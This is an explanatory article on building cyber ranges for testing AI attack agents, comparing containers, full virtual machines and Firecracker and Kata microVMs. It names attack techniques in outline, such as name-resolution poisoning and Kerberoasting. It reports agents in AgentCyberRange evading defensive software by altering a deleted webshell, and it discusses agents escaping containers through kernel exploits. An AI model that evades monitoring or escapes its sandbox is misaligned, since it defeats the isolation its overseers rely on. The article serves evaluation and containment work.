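# MicroVMs, nested virtualization and mixed ranges for testing AI attackers

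## What a test network must reproduce, and what runs underneath it

A cyber range is an emulated network of several computers on which people can practise or measure attacks without harming a real organisation. The definition in the European Cyber Security Organisation's catalogue, *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), also includes simulated attacks, users and their activity, and outside internet services. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) traces the public record of ranges back to the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range. It also repeats an older distinction between simulations, which model a network purely in software and scale easily, and emulations, which run real systems, usually on virtual hardware, and cost more. An AI agent that types commands needs a system that actually executes them, so ranges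 for AI attackers are emulations.

Evaluators of AI systems used capture-the-flag challenges before they used ranges. In these puzzles, the player breaks into a server and finds a hidden string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, wanted more than these challenges. A typical challenge is a handful of Docker containers on a flat network, where one quick scan shows everything. It usually involves only Linux and seldom includes monitoring for intruders. AISI decided against adding network-separation software to its containers because Windows machines and realistic monitoring would still have been hard to host. It put virtual machines on large physical servers instead.

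That was a decision about the range's substrate, the technology that runs its hosts. The substrate can be containers, microVMs, full virtual machines or a mixture, and the choice affects cost and speed. It can also create a fidelity gap, a difference between the range and a real network that changes which attacks or defences work. For example, a missing Windows domain is a fidelity gap, but a slow virtual disk usually isn't.

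These gaps matter more now that models finish the ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately built a route through it. Once a model solves a range every time, the range can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is, and much of the remaining debate is about how closely the range resembled a real network.

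### How a trial runs

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small trial in which an AI agent attacks A Game of Active Directory, a public practice network of five Windows virtual machines. Happe and Cito add a sixth machine to the same network segment as the agent's foothold. It runs Kali Linux, a distribution full of attack tools. The language model runs elsewhere, usually in its maker's cloud. A Python program sends the model its task, runs each command the model proposes on the Kali machine over SSH (an encrypted remote login) and returns the output. This loop continues for up to two hours, and the score is the number of user accounts the agent has fully compromised. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the network after each run because the agent's actions are destructive. A fresh installation takes two to three hours.

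Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, divides the work in the same way. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the framework stays outside the test environment and sends in the commands the model requests. The substrate therefore has to run the targets and the agent's tools, but not the model.

Starting points and scoring vary between papers. At its hardest setting, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only the address of an entry machine and a limit of 500 steps and two hours. Software then checks each host for marker files. For some tasks, a marker in a folder open to ordinary accounts is enough, while others need one in the home folder of root, the Linux administrator. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) counts flags in some ranges and, in others, the hosts on which the agent reaches root or SYSTEM,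 the most powerful built-in account on Windows.

AISI counts steps along an attack path. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

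A score means little unless the reader knows what access the agent started with. Ghanem said AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake in Zero Energy opened internal systems to the agents from the start, giving them more access than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

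Trials can also be long. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median time to solve Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. A dozen consecutive runs of that length would occupy the network for about a week. Evaluators therefore want many identical copies of a range and a quick way to reset them, and the substrates differ a great deal in how well they provide both.

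### An example range

Consider a small company with seven hosts on two subnets, joined by a router that also acts as a firewall.

| Host | Operating system | Subnet | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Linux | Server, 10.0.1.x | Public site; the agent starts here |
| Database | Linux | Server, 10.0.1.x | Stores the site's data and some passwords |
| File server | Linux | Office, 10.0.2.x | Shared folders for staff |
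| Domain controller | Windows Server | Office, 10.0.2.x | Checks logins for the whole company |
| Workstation 1 | Windows | Office, 10.0.2.x | Staff computer |
| Workstation 2 | Windows | Office, 10.0.2.x | Staff computer |
| Monitoring sensor | Linux | Both, listening only | Inspects copies of the traffic and raises alerts |

Most companies manage their Windows accounts and machines with Microsoft's Active Directory, which groups them into a domain. The domain controller is an attacker's main target because it holds the account database, and whoever controls it can log in almost anywhere.

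The layout of a test network is ordinary. *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing* (Palk, 2026) starts from a practice lab with a domain controller, a couple of servers and a couple of workstations. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) uses a Windows domain with segmented subnets and a separate server network. Larger ranges mostly add hosts and decoys. The eight ranges in AgentCyberRange, for example, have 15 to 23 hosts each.

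### One system call, from program to disk

Suppose a visitor requests a page and the web server has to read it from disk. On a physical machine, the processor lets only the kernel, the core of the operating system, operate the disk. The web server is an ordinary program, so it has to make a system call to the kernel. It places a number for the operation in a processor register (on 64-bit x86 Linux, 0 means "read"), adds the details, and executes a special instruction. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set at start-up. The kernel checks that the program has the file open for reading and works out which disk blocks hold it. If memory holds no copy, the kernel's disk driver writes a command to the disk controller. The controller copies the data into memory and signals that it has finished, and the kernel passes the data to the program.

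Programs in a container make calls to the kernel in the same way. A container is a group of isolated processes that share the kernel of the machine they run on. The kernel gives the group its own view of files, processes and network interfaces, limits its use of memory and processor time, and may reject certain calls. But if the web server, database and file server are three containers on one machine, all three call the same kernel, so they share its version and bugs. A Windows program cannot run alongside them on a Linux kernel, which does not implement Windows calls.

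A full virtual machine is an emulated computer with firmware, a broad set of devices and its own operating system. The hypervisor is the software that runs such machines and divides the hardware among them. The web server's system call now goes to the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine, and on modern processors it does so without involving the hypervisor. When the guest kernel's driver writes to the emulated disk controller, the processor suspends the guest and gives control to the hypervisor, which passes the request to a program that imitates the device. That program makes a system call to the host's kernel to read the right part of the virtual disk, which is a large file. The read therefore passes through two kernels. The guest kernel can be of any version or make, including Windows.

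A microVM also has its own guest kernel, but only a few emulated devices. Most of these are designed for virtual machines. The guest's driver writes a request to memory it shares with the host and sends a signal, so the host doesn't have to imitate a real controller register by register. The host usually loads a kernel directly into memory and starts it, without conventional firmware. Full virtual machines can use the same efficient devices, but they also provide the rest of a PC, which a standard Windows installation needs.

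Evaluators can also stack and mix these. In nested virtualization, a customer rents a cloud virtual machine (the outer guest) and runs a hypervisor inside it to start more virtual machines (the inner guests), if the processor and provider allow it. A mixed range puts containers and virtual machines on the same emulated network. How well any substrate contains an agent is separate from how faithfully it reproduces a network.

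### Frames, packets and broadcasts

Hosts on the same network segment exchange frames at layer 2. Each frame carries the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving network cards. A switch records which addresses lie behind each of its ports and forwards frames accordingly. In a range, the switch is normally software, such as a Linux bridge or Open vSwitch, and is called a virtual switch. A frame sent to the special "everyone" address is called a broadcast, and the switch sends it out through every port. The hosts that receive it form a broadcast domain.

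Layer 3 is the level of IP addresses, where routers carry packets from one segment to another. Routers do not normally pass broadcasts on, so the example range has two broadcast domains.

The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) connects the two levels. Say Workstation 1, at 10.0.2.21, has a packet for the file server at 10.0.2.10. Both addresses are on the office subnet, so the workstation has to send the packet directly, in a frame, and needs the file server's hardware address to do so. It broadcasts a request naming 10.0.2.10 to every host on the subnet. The file server replies with its hardware address, which the workstation stores for a while. For a packet to the web server, on the other subnet, the workstation looks up the router's hardware address instead. ARP can't verify replies, so an attacker on the segment can claim the file server's IP address for a different machine and intercept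 the file server's traffic.

A multicast frame is addressed to the hosts that have joined a group, rather than to one host or all of them. Windows machines have long used multicast and broadcast as a fallback for finding each other by name. Suppose an employee mistypes the name of the file server. The company's name server has no entry for the misspelled name, so the workstation sends the query to the whole segment. In name-resolution poisoning, the attacker answers that query falsely. The workstation then connects to the attacker's machine and tries to log in, sending a value computed from the employee's password. The attacker can test password guesses against that value offline or relay the login to another server.

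All of this depends on the agent receiving the query, which it would if it had taken over the file server, but not if it were on the web server.

### Four kinds of fidelity gap

A plausible attack on the example range meets four kinds of gap: in the kernel, the operating system, the network segment and defensive monitoring.

The agent begins with the web server's limited account and tries to get root. It can do this by exploiting a kernel bug, but whether that works depends on the kernel's version and settings. A real company may have an old, unpatched kernel on its web server and a newer one on its database. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so they cannot reproduce that difference. A successful kernel exploit would also give the agent control of the machine running the range, which has no counterpart in the company's network. This affects scores too, because "root" inside a container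 often gives less control than root on a computer.

Suppose the agent finds a password in the database that also works on the file server. From then on, its targets run Windows. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes attacks on company networks as typically targeting Active Directory, with the attacker using stolen credentials to move from host to host until it has administrator rights over the domain. Linux software can imitate part of this (Samba, for example, can act as a domain controller), but it does not reproduce the Windows process that holds logged-in users' credentials in memory, a common target of real intruders. For this kind of attack, the operating-system gap is probably the largest of the four.

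The segment gap can make a range too easy or too hard. On the flat container networks that Ghanem described, the agent could reach the domain controller from its first minute without going through the file server. But if the virtual network drops broadcasts and multicasts, as some do, name-resolution poisoning fails for a reason that would not exist in a real office. Even a perfect segment, on any substrate, needs users, real or simulated, because the attacker has nothing to answer until one of them mistypes the name of the file server.

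Most published ranges have been weakest on monitoring. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tooling and no penalty for setting off alerts, which made them easier targets. According to Thesis9, Zero Energy added automated controls but had no security team watching and responding. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are decoy services that legitimate users have no reason to touch. A watchful defender might have stopped the agents at that point.

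Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of AI defenders by running the same ranges with and without them. On both a 6-host and a 30-host network, the attacker captured every flag without defenders and none against the most effective defensive arrangement. In a commercial enterprise scenario, the number of compromised hosts fell by 45%. The defenders hardened the machines as well as monitoring them, so these figures overstate the effect of monitoring alone. Still, the differences are large enough that an attacker's score on an unmonitored range is a poor guide to its performance on a monitored network.

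The substrate determines part of this gap. The sensor in the example range needs a virtual switch that will copy traffic to it, and endpoint monitoring of the workstations needs real Windows machines. Endpoint monitoring also needs room for extra servers. Palk had to set up two more to add free endpoint-monitoring software to his small lab.

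## The case for one substrate throughout, containers or virtual machines

A range is easiest to build and maintain when every host runs on the same substrate, because one set of tools can start, connect and reset them all. Builders who use only containers mostly argue that they are cheaper, since the same hardware holds more hosts and more copies of the range. Those who use only full virtual machines say containers leave out too much of a company network, especially Windows.

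### Testing containers against virtual machines

The most direct comparison predates AI attackers. In *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range* (2020), Nakata and Otsuka asked whether containers could replace virtual machines in ranges for training people. They put the cost of setting up and maintaining such a range at millions of dollars, partly because a class can need more than 100 virtual machines at once.

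They first compared resource use by starting more and more virtual machines on one computer, each with Ubuntu Linux, a desktop and 1 GB of memory, and then doing the same with containers holding the same software. The containers used less than a tenth of the memory, processor time and storage. A virtual machine uses more because it reserves its memory in advance and runs a complete operating system, including services the exercise doesn't use, while a container runs only the processes it needs.

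An idle desktop is close to the best case for containers, though, because nearly everything the virtual machine does is overhead. A busy database or a large Java application needs its memory on any substrate. Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published comparisons in *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* and also found that containers generally start faster, have smaller images and pack more densely. But the benefits depended on the workload, the storage and network drivers, the resource limits and the experimental design. "Under a tenth" is therefore a result for one set-up and shouldn't be used to plan a server purchase.

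Nakata and Otsuka's other question was whether the same attacks work. They treated the operating system and hardware as a box that answers a program's system calls. If a container and a virtual machine give equivalent answers, a vulnerable program behaves the same way in both, and so does an attack on it. They measured the agreement with

J = |V ∩ C| / |V ∪ C|

where V is the set of results from the virtual machine and C is the set from the container. J is the number of results the two have in common, divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means complete agreement. Nakata and Otsuka assumed that a virtual machine behaves like a physical one and did not test a physical one.

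Nakata and Otsuka used a MacBook Pro running Ubuntu, with Docker for the containers and VirtualBox, a desktop hypervisor, for the virtual machines. The targets were Metasploitable 2 and 3, which are deliberately vulnerable practice systems. No official container versions existed, so they copied the virtual machines' files into container images, leaving out a few system folders that containers don't need, including /boot, which holds the Linux kernel.

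They then ran four scanners against both versions. OpenVAS scans for known vulnerabilities, Nmap for open ports and the services behind them, ZAP for flaws in web applications, and Nikto2 for problems in web servers. Finally, they tried 21 modules from Metasploit, a standard attack toolkit. Nine were exploits, and the other 12 were auxiliary modules such as scanners and login checks.

All 21 modules worked on both versions, and all of the four scanners except ZAP gave matching results. Over all items, J was 0.993. The paper's conclusion gives 0.997, but the abstract also gives 99.3%, so 0.993 is probably the intended figure.

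### What the 0.993 leaves out

The results did not match at first. OpenVAS missed several vulnerabilities in the containers, and Nmap missed some services, especially those for remote connections. A virtual machine boots an operating system, which starts its services, while a container normally starts only the program its builder names. Nakata and Otsuka found the missing services, started them and corrected their settings until the scan results matched. The 0.993 is therefore what a careful builder can achieve with a virtual machine to check against. A builder without one might never notice that a service was missing, and an agent would get no credit for an attack that should have worked.

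The remaining disagreement is also larger than the headline suggests. On Metasploitable 2, ZAP reported 358 possible SQL injections (flaws that let an attacker send commands to a database) in the virtual machine and 422 in the container. For one type of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser, it reported 1,075 in the virtual machine and 1,000 in the container. Taking the smaller count in each category as the overlap and the larger as the union gives a similarity of about 0.94 for ZAP on that target. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between scans, but Nakata and Otsuka give no repeat scan of the same virtual machine that would show how much.

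Nakata and Otsuka also put the containers on the same network segment as the host, with no restrictions on traffic between them. By default, Docker places containers on a private network inside the host, and outside machines can reach only the ports that the builder publishes. Their setup was sensible for a range, but it means the result doesn't carry over to containers started with default settings.

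They excluded attacks on anything the containers share with the host, such as the kernel and the host's configuration, because these can affect the whole computer. In a small test, exhausting a virtual machine's memory slowed only that machine. Doing the same from a container slowed the whole computer, and filling the storage stopped it. Docker can cap what each container uses, which may reduce this problem but doesn't protect against kernel bugs.

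Both targets ran Linux, and none of the 21 modules attacked a kernel. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, for known weaknesses in Linux services, a carefully configured container is about as good a target as a virtual machine. That is narrower than its authors' suggestion that containers could become the new standard for ranges, but it would still cover much of what an attacker does to the web server and database in the example range.

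### Container-only ranges for AI agents

AgentCyberRange, a recent benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses containers throughout. Its eight ranges have a total of 156 hosts, of which 43 lie on an intended attack path and 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range has three to seven subnets on separate Docker networks. Only a few hosts connect to two networks, so the agent has to take over one of those and tunnel through it to go deeper. This shows that builders of typical capture-the-flag challenges use flat networks out of habit, not because containers require them.

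Liu and colleagues ran everything on one server with 32 processor cores and 247 GiB of memory. At the 2 GB that Nakata and Otsuka gave each virtual machine in their attack tests, 156 virtual machines would reserve 312 GB, more than the server has. But a single trial needs only one range, and the largest has 23 hosts, which would take 46 GB, so the server could run any one of these ranges as virtual machines. It could hold only about five copies of the largest, too few for an evaluator who wants to run dozens of trials at once.

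The defences are programs inside the containers. In one range, a background program on a file-sharing server quarantines suspicious files, monitors processes and outgoing connections, and stops those it classifies as malicious. Some hosts in other ranges restart periodically, so an attacking agent has to set up a way back in. In selected ranges, an AI agent acts as a defender and responds to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. The attacking agents got past some of these defences. When the defensive software deleted a webshell (a script that runs an attacker's commands on a web server), they altered the script and regained access. This is evidence that the agents can adapt, but the software was written to resemble a security product, and commercial products may be harder to evade.

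Liu and colleagues tested six models at three levels of help. The table gives the models' success rates after the initial break-in, first when they had only the entry addresses and then when they had the network layout and specific weaknesses.

| Model | Entry addresses only: average of three attempts | Entry addresses only: success in any of three | Layout and weaknesses: average of three attempts |
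|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude 12 trials in which the model refused to continue. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the rates don't show what the best models can do now.

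Most of the failures that Liu and colleagues describe have little to do with the substrate. In one range, agents took over Confluence, a company wiki, but did not search it for the passwords that would have let them into the next system. They also spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. An agent that makes these mistakes in a container would probably make them in a virtual machine too.

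Containers can even support some attacks that gain root. In one trial, GPT-5.5 became root on its first host through a database service that was accessible only from that host. On the next host, it abused a program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Both weaknesses were in ordinary programs, so the shared kernel made no difference. If the agent had exploited the kernel instead, it would have broken into the server running the range. Liu and colleagues tell the agent that markers placed through Docker or a hypervisor don't count, but that instruction does not prevent an escape.

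Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, make a better case for containers, based on scale. AI agents attacked 257 vulnerable applications separately and, for the 239 where this worked, recorded what the attack required and what access it gave. The software then linked applications where one attack gave what the next required, such as command access. This produced 1,840 candidate ranges, each with a path through three hosts. Another agent attacked every candidate from end to end, and Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,148 in which it succeeded.

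Starting a candidate and making the first complete attack took 16.2 minutes on average. By comparison, a fresh installation of A Game of Active Directory, the Windows practice network, takes two to three hours before any attack begins. Testing every range by attacking it is practical only if ranges start quickly. These tests matter because a range can start correctly and still be useless. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed the checks on their hosts and network, but the agent completed an attack in only 120. The other 70 appeared to work, but nobody had shown that an attack could succeed.

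Having many ranges also allows controlled comparisons. Jiang and colleagues placed each attack path in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts. Each of the four models they tested had a success rate roughly ten percentage points lower in the largest network than in the smallest, and the number of tool calls rose by half or more. An evaluator with two or three hand-built ranges could not separate the effect of network size from the difficulty of the path.

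The word "range" sometimes refers to something much smaller than networks like those of Liu and colleagues. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists ten Docker-based cyber ranges with a total of 14 challenges. In one of them, the player guesses a WordPress password and then gains root through a badly configured administration tool.

### Why AISI chose virtual machines

AISI's Inspect framework already supported containers when AISI began building ranges, so continuing with them would have been easy. AISI could have kept Kubernetes, which runs containers across many computers, and added Cilium to control which containers could contact each other. Ghanem said this would have approximated firewalls and separate subnets but left other problems unsolved.

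Support for systems other than Linux was one reason to choose virtual machines instead, and research testbeds show the same pattern. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 18 testbeds for AI attackers. The four with Windows targets all used virtual machines, and none of the three listed as container-based included Windows. They conclude that containers effectively rule out Windows test cases. They also recommend virtual machines for system-level attacks, because containers cannot safely offer kernel vulnerabilities.

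*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, a benchmark from September 2026, illustrates the second point. Docker builds and launches its environments, but the targets are virtual machines. Each Linux vulnerability comes with a specially built kernel, and every attempt starts with a clean copy. The Windows targets run the last kernel version before Microsoft's fix, with a second virtual machine attached as a debugger. An exploit that crashes the kernel takes down only the target.

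Ghanem also preferred virtual machines because they allow realistic monitoring. Companies usually monitor their computers with software that collects events from the kernel, such as new processes and changed files. Builders can install this software on a virtual machine just as a company would on an office computer. Containers share one kernel, so events from every host in the range are mixed with those from the server underneath. A builder can sort the events by container, but the software then no longer works as it would in a company.

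Ghanem also wanted close control over the network. Each virtual machine has its own emulated network card, which the builder can attach to any virtual switch. A router can be a virtual machine running real firewall software. This argument against containers is weaker than the other two, because Liu and colleagues built segmented networks without virtual machines. It is stronger against Kubernetes, where containers can normally all reach one another unless someone adds rules.

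### What the Inspect plugins are for

AISI kept containers alongside virtual machines, and describes three Inspect plugins for creating test environments. The Docker Compose plugin runs groups of containers and is the easy way to start. The Kubernetes plugin is for more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Proxmox is an open-source platform for managing virtual machines on physical servers, and Ghanem said it was the tool AISI was exploring in most depth.

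The stated reason for the Proxmox plugin is isolation, whereas Ghanem's talk was mainly about realism. AISI advises evaluators to consider separately which tools the model may use, how well the environment protects the host, and what the model can reach over the network. A simple Linux puzzle could therefore need a virtual machine if the model might try to escape, even though a container would be enough to reproduce the puzzle.

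UK AISI builds Docker support into Inspect and lets developers add other environments as extensions. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* includes a plugin for virtual machines rented from Amazon and an independent developer's plugin for Vagrant, a tool that can work with several hypervisors. According to UK AISI's *inspect k8s sandbox*, Inspect's Kubernetes plugin follows the conventions of AISI's own infrastructure, and other organisations may have to adapt it.

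METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the combination AISI rejected for its ranges, Kubernetes with Cilium, for a different purpose. METR's *sandbox network isolation* explains that it runs evaluations on Kubernetes and uses Cilium to set the network access for each one. METR wants to keep evaluations apart from one another and from its own systems, and Cilium can do that without resembling a company's firewall.

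### Ludus and Crate

Ludus is an open-source tool that builds ranges on Proxmox from a single text file. In *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, Palmer and Chen use it to combine A Game of Active Directory with a Linux machine containing the XZ backdoor, real malware that lets an attacker run commands as root through the remote-login service. The guide comes from Elastic, which sells the monitoring software used in the range, but the set-up shows what a range made only of virtual machines can offer.

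The file lists each machine's name, template, memory and VLAN, which is a separate segment on a shared switch. The first domain controller, for example, uses a Windows Server 2019 template with 4 GB of memory and two processors on VLAN 10. Ludus supports up to 255 VLANs. It builds the templates with Packer and configures the machines with Ansible. Ansible also installs Elastic's monitoring agent on every Windows and Linux machine, so the range reports kernel-level events as soon as it starts.

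The benefit is clearest in the attacks. One step exploits a bug in the Windows print service to create an administrator account. Another takes password hashes from the memory of the Windows login process. In a technique called Kerberoasting, the attacker requests a login ticket encrypted with a service account's password and tries to crack the password offline. The domain controller records the request in its security log, where defenders can look for an unusually weak type of encryption. Because Windows itself writes the log entry, an evaluator can test whether an agent would set off an alert that a company might use.

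A range running live malware must stay off the internet, but its monitoring agents send their data to Elastic's cloud. Ludus has a testing mode that blocks outside traffic except to addresses the builder allows. Palmer and Chen open only the connections that the monitoring needs and reach the machines through an encrypted tunnel.

Virtual machines also let a builder do a slow installation once rather than before every trial. Crate, a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, has used virtual machines for exercises since 2008. Its software builds networks from a written description, sets up Windows domains and creates user accounts from lists of names. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains that operators can save a snapshot of a finished network and return to it at any time. Snapshots don't reduce the memory that each running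 copy needs.

### What each side concedes

Liu and colleagues say they do not test attacks on Windows domains. They also leave out phishing and other social engineering, attacks on cloud permissions, and compromises of software suppliers. Most of these omissions are choices about the scenario, and a builder could add the missing attacks without changing the substrate. Adding real Windows domain controllers, however, would mean adding virtual machines.

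Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to straight-line chains of known vulnerabilities in container networks. Ghanem had raised a related objection, that automatically generated ranges tend to lose the context that connects one part of a real network to another, such as a document on one machine that shows how the rest is organised. This objection applies more to automation than to containers. Six experienced security specialists helped build the AgentCyberRange benchmark, and its Confluence wiki contains that kind of clue.

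Ghanem conceded that virtual-machine ranges are hard to build, because building them takes people who understand Windows, firewalls and monitoring. He suspected that good ranges are scarce because those people are busy defending real networks. AISI's ranges at the time ran on virtual machines, as he preferred, but they also had no simulated users for an agent to deceive.

Happe and Cito add that borrowed virtual machines, in training networks such as A Game of Active Directory, contain dozens of possible attack paths, and no authoritative list of them exists. An evaluator can count the accounts and machines an agent takes over but cannot tell what share of the available weaknesses it found. In earlier work with a Linux training machine, Happe and colleagues saw models take the same easy routes every time. The researchers then replaced that machine with a set of virtual machines, each with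 a single type of vulnerability. This made the results easier to interpret, but the targets were less like real computers.

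## The case for microVMs: Firecracker and Kata Containers

A microVM is designed to give each host its own kernel, as a full virtual machine does, with little more overhead than a container. Ideally, an agent could attack any kernel in a network of Linux microVMs without endangering the server underneath, and one server could still run many copies of the network.

MicroVMs come from cloud computing. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Lambda service runs short programs for many customers on shared servers, and at first AWS kept those customers apart with ordinary virtual machines. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choice at the time as strong isolation with high overhead or weaker isolation with low overhead. AWS built Firecracker to get strong isolation with low overhead and released it as open source in 2018. Kata Containers is a separate open-source project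 that runs ordinary containers inside small virtual machines, and Firecracker is one of the hypervisors it can use.

### How Firecracker starts a machine

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that sets up a virtual machine and imitates its devices. It relies on KVM, a component of the Linux kernel that gives programs access to the processor's virtualization features through the file /dev/kvm. Firecracker opens this file and uses KVM to create a virtual machine with memory and virtual processors. The guest's code then runs directly on the real processor. When the guest signals a device, such as the disk, KVM returns control to Firecracker, which carries out the request. Firecracker therefore needs a server with a working KVM, either a physical machine or a cloud machine that allows nested virtualization.

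Every microVM has its own Firecracker process. Last Week in AWS's *Firecracker internals* describes a thread in this process for the control interface, another for the monitor itself and one for each virtual processor. A range of seven microVMs therefore runs as seven ordinary processes on the server, and an evaluator can limit or kill one without disturbing the rest. Firecracker's project overview recommends starting each process through a helper called the jailer, which restricts what the process can reach and then drops its privileges. An agent that broke through the virtual hardware would still have to escape the restricted process.

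The builder supplies a Linux kernel, a disk image and some settings. iximiuz Labs' *Run Your First Firecracker microVM* describes two common ways to do this. The builder can start the machine in one step from a configuration file, or send requests to the control interface to specify the kernel and disk and then start the machine. Firecracker loads the kernel into the guest's memory and starts the virtual processor on it, skipping the firmware and boot program that an ordinary PC would run first.

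Firecracker's FAQ lists six emulated devices: a network card, a disk, a communication channel between guest and host, a "balloon" that lets the host take back unused memory, a serial console, and a keyboard controller used only to stop the machine. It has no graphics card, sound or USB. The list has since grown a little, and the notes for version 1.16.0 mention persistent-memory devices and a preview feature for adding disks and network cards to a running machine. The original design also left out the PCI bus, through which a PC normally finds its devices, but current versions offer it as an option.

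The short device list keeps the program small. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose monitor that Proxmox and many other platforms use. Less code should mean fewer bugs through which an agent could escape, but some risk remains because the guest also depends on KVM and the rest of the server's kernel.

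Firecracker can also pause a running microVM and save its memory, processor state and device state as a snapshot. The builder keeps a matching copy of the disk. To restore the microVM, a new Firecracker process loads the snapshot and resumes the microVM from the same instruction. The microVM can resume before all its saved memory is loaded, because the server fetches each part when the microVM first uses it.

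### Start time and memory

Almost every description of Firecracker cites a start time of 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of 5 MiB. Both are upper limits from Firecracker's specification, for a microVM with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a specially tuned kernel. The start time is measured from the start command to when Linux launches its first program, so it excludes loading a web server or database. The 5 MiB covers the monitor's memory use but not the guest's own memory.

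Other published boot times reflect less favourable conditions. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) includes network set-up and a few background programs in its boot time. Unikraft gives a time for an ordinary Linux guest, and PipeOps' *fc-cri Architecture & Design Document* gives one for Kata. Both come from competitors, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. Northflank, a cloud company, lists a figure for Cloud Hypervisor, another small monitor built on KVM and the one it mainly uses.

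| Source | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's specification | Start command to first program, tuned kernel | 125 ms or less |
| Northflank | Cloud Hypervisor, boot to first program | Under 100 ms |
| Brooker and colleagues | Firecracker boot with network and background programs | About 200 ms |
| Unikraft | Firecracker with an ordinary Linux guest | About 330 ms or more |
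| PipeOps | Cold start with Kata Containers | 500 ms or more |
| Firecracker's snapshot tests | Target for restoring 2 processors and 512 MB | Under 8 ms on Intel, under 3 ms on ARM |

These are all short compared with an AI agent's trial that lasts many hours, so saving a minute at the start hardly matters. Speed matters more when a person is waiting. The blog post *Firecracker* (2021) describes a puzzle website that gives each player a virtual machine. A rented cloud machine took about a minute to boot and QEMU took at least 20 seconds, while fairly large Ubuntu machines started on Firecracker in less than a second. Faster booting would also help evaluators who run thousands of short trials.

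Restoring a snapshot can save more time than a fast boot, because it also skips starting the applications. Brooker and colleagues found that loading and preparing a customer's program often took up to 60 seconds, with Java programs usually the slowest. The Confluence wiki in AgentCyberRange is a large Java program, so a builder could start it once, save the machine and restore it ready for use. Full virtual machines also have snapshots, and Crate's operators already use them this way, but Firecracker restores its snapshots faster.

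Firecracker saves memory, but the saving can be small compared with what the guests themselves need. A second blog post, *Firecracker* (2020), summarises the design paper's measurements of memory overhead, which is about 3 MB per machine for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. The total overhead for the 156 hosts in AgentCyberRange would be about 0.5 GB with Firecracker and 20 GB with QEMU. But if each guest needs 2 GB of its own, the guests add 312 GB, and the choice of monitor changes the total by only about 6%.

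Most of the possible saving comes from giving each guest less memory and not reserving all of it in advance. By default, the server supplies memory to a Firecracker guest only as the guest uses it. A builder could therefore start 156 microVMs of 2 GB each on Liu and colleagues' 247 GiB server, as long as they never all used their full memory at once. Full virtual machines on KVM can work this way too, so this saving is not unique to microVMs. MicroVMs help more when guests are small, because a full virtual machine's overhead of 131 MB is minor beside 2 GB but more than doubles the memory needed for a guest that uses only 100 MB.

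### How Kata Containers puts a container in a virtual machine

A builder who uses Firecracker directly has to prepare a kernel and a disk for every kind of host, while Kata Containers starts from the container images most builders already have.

Kubernetes would normally start the example range's web server through a container runtime that creates isolated processes on the host's kernel. Kata supplies a different runtime, which starts a small virtual machine from a Linux kernel and a minimal system disk that come with Kata. A program called the Kata agent (not an AI agent) starts inside the guest. The runtime sends it instructions over a channel between host and guest, and the agent creates the container there, using the same kernel features as any other container. The web server then runs in a container inside a virtual machine that has its own kernel.

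Kubernetes groups closely related containers into pods, and Kata creates one virtual machine per pod. Containers in the same pod still share a kernel, so a range builder should give each emulated host its own pod.

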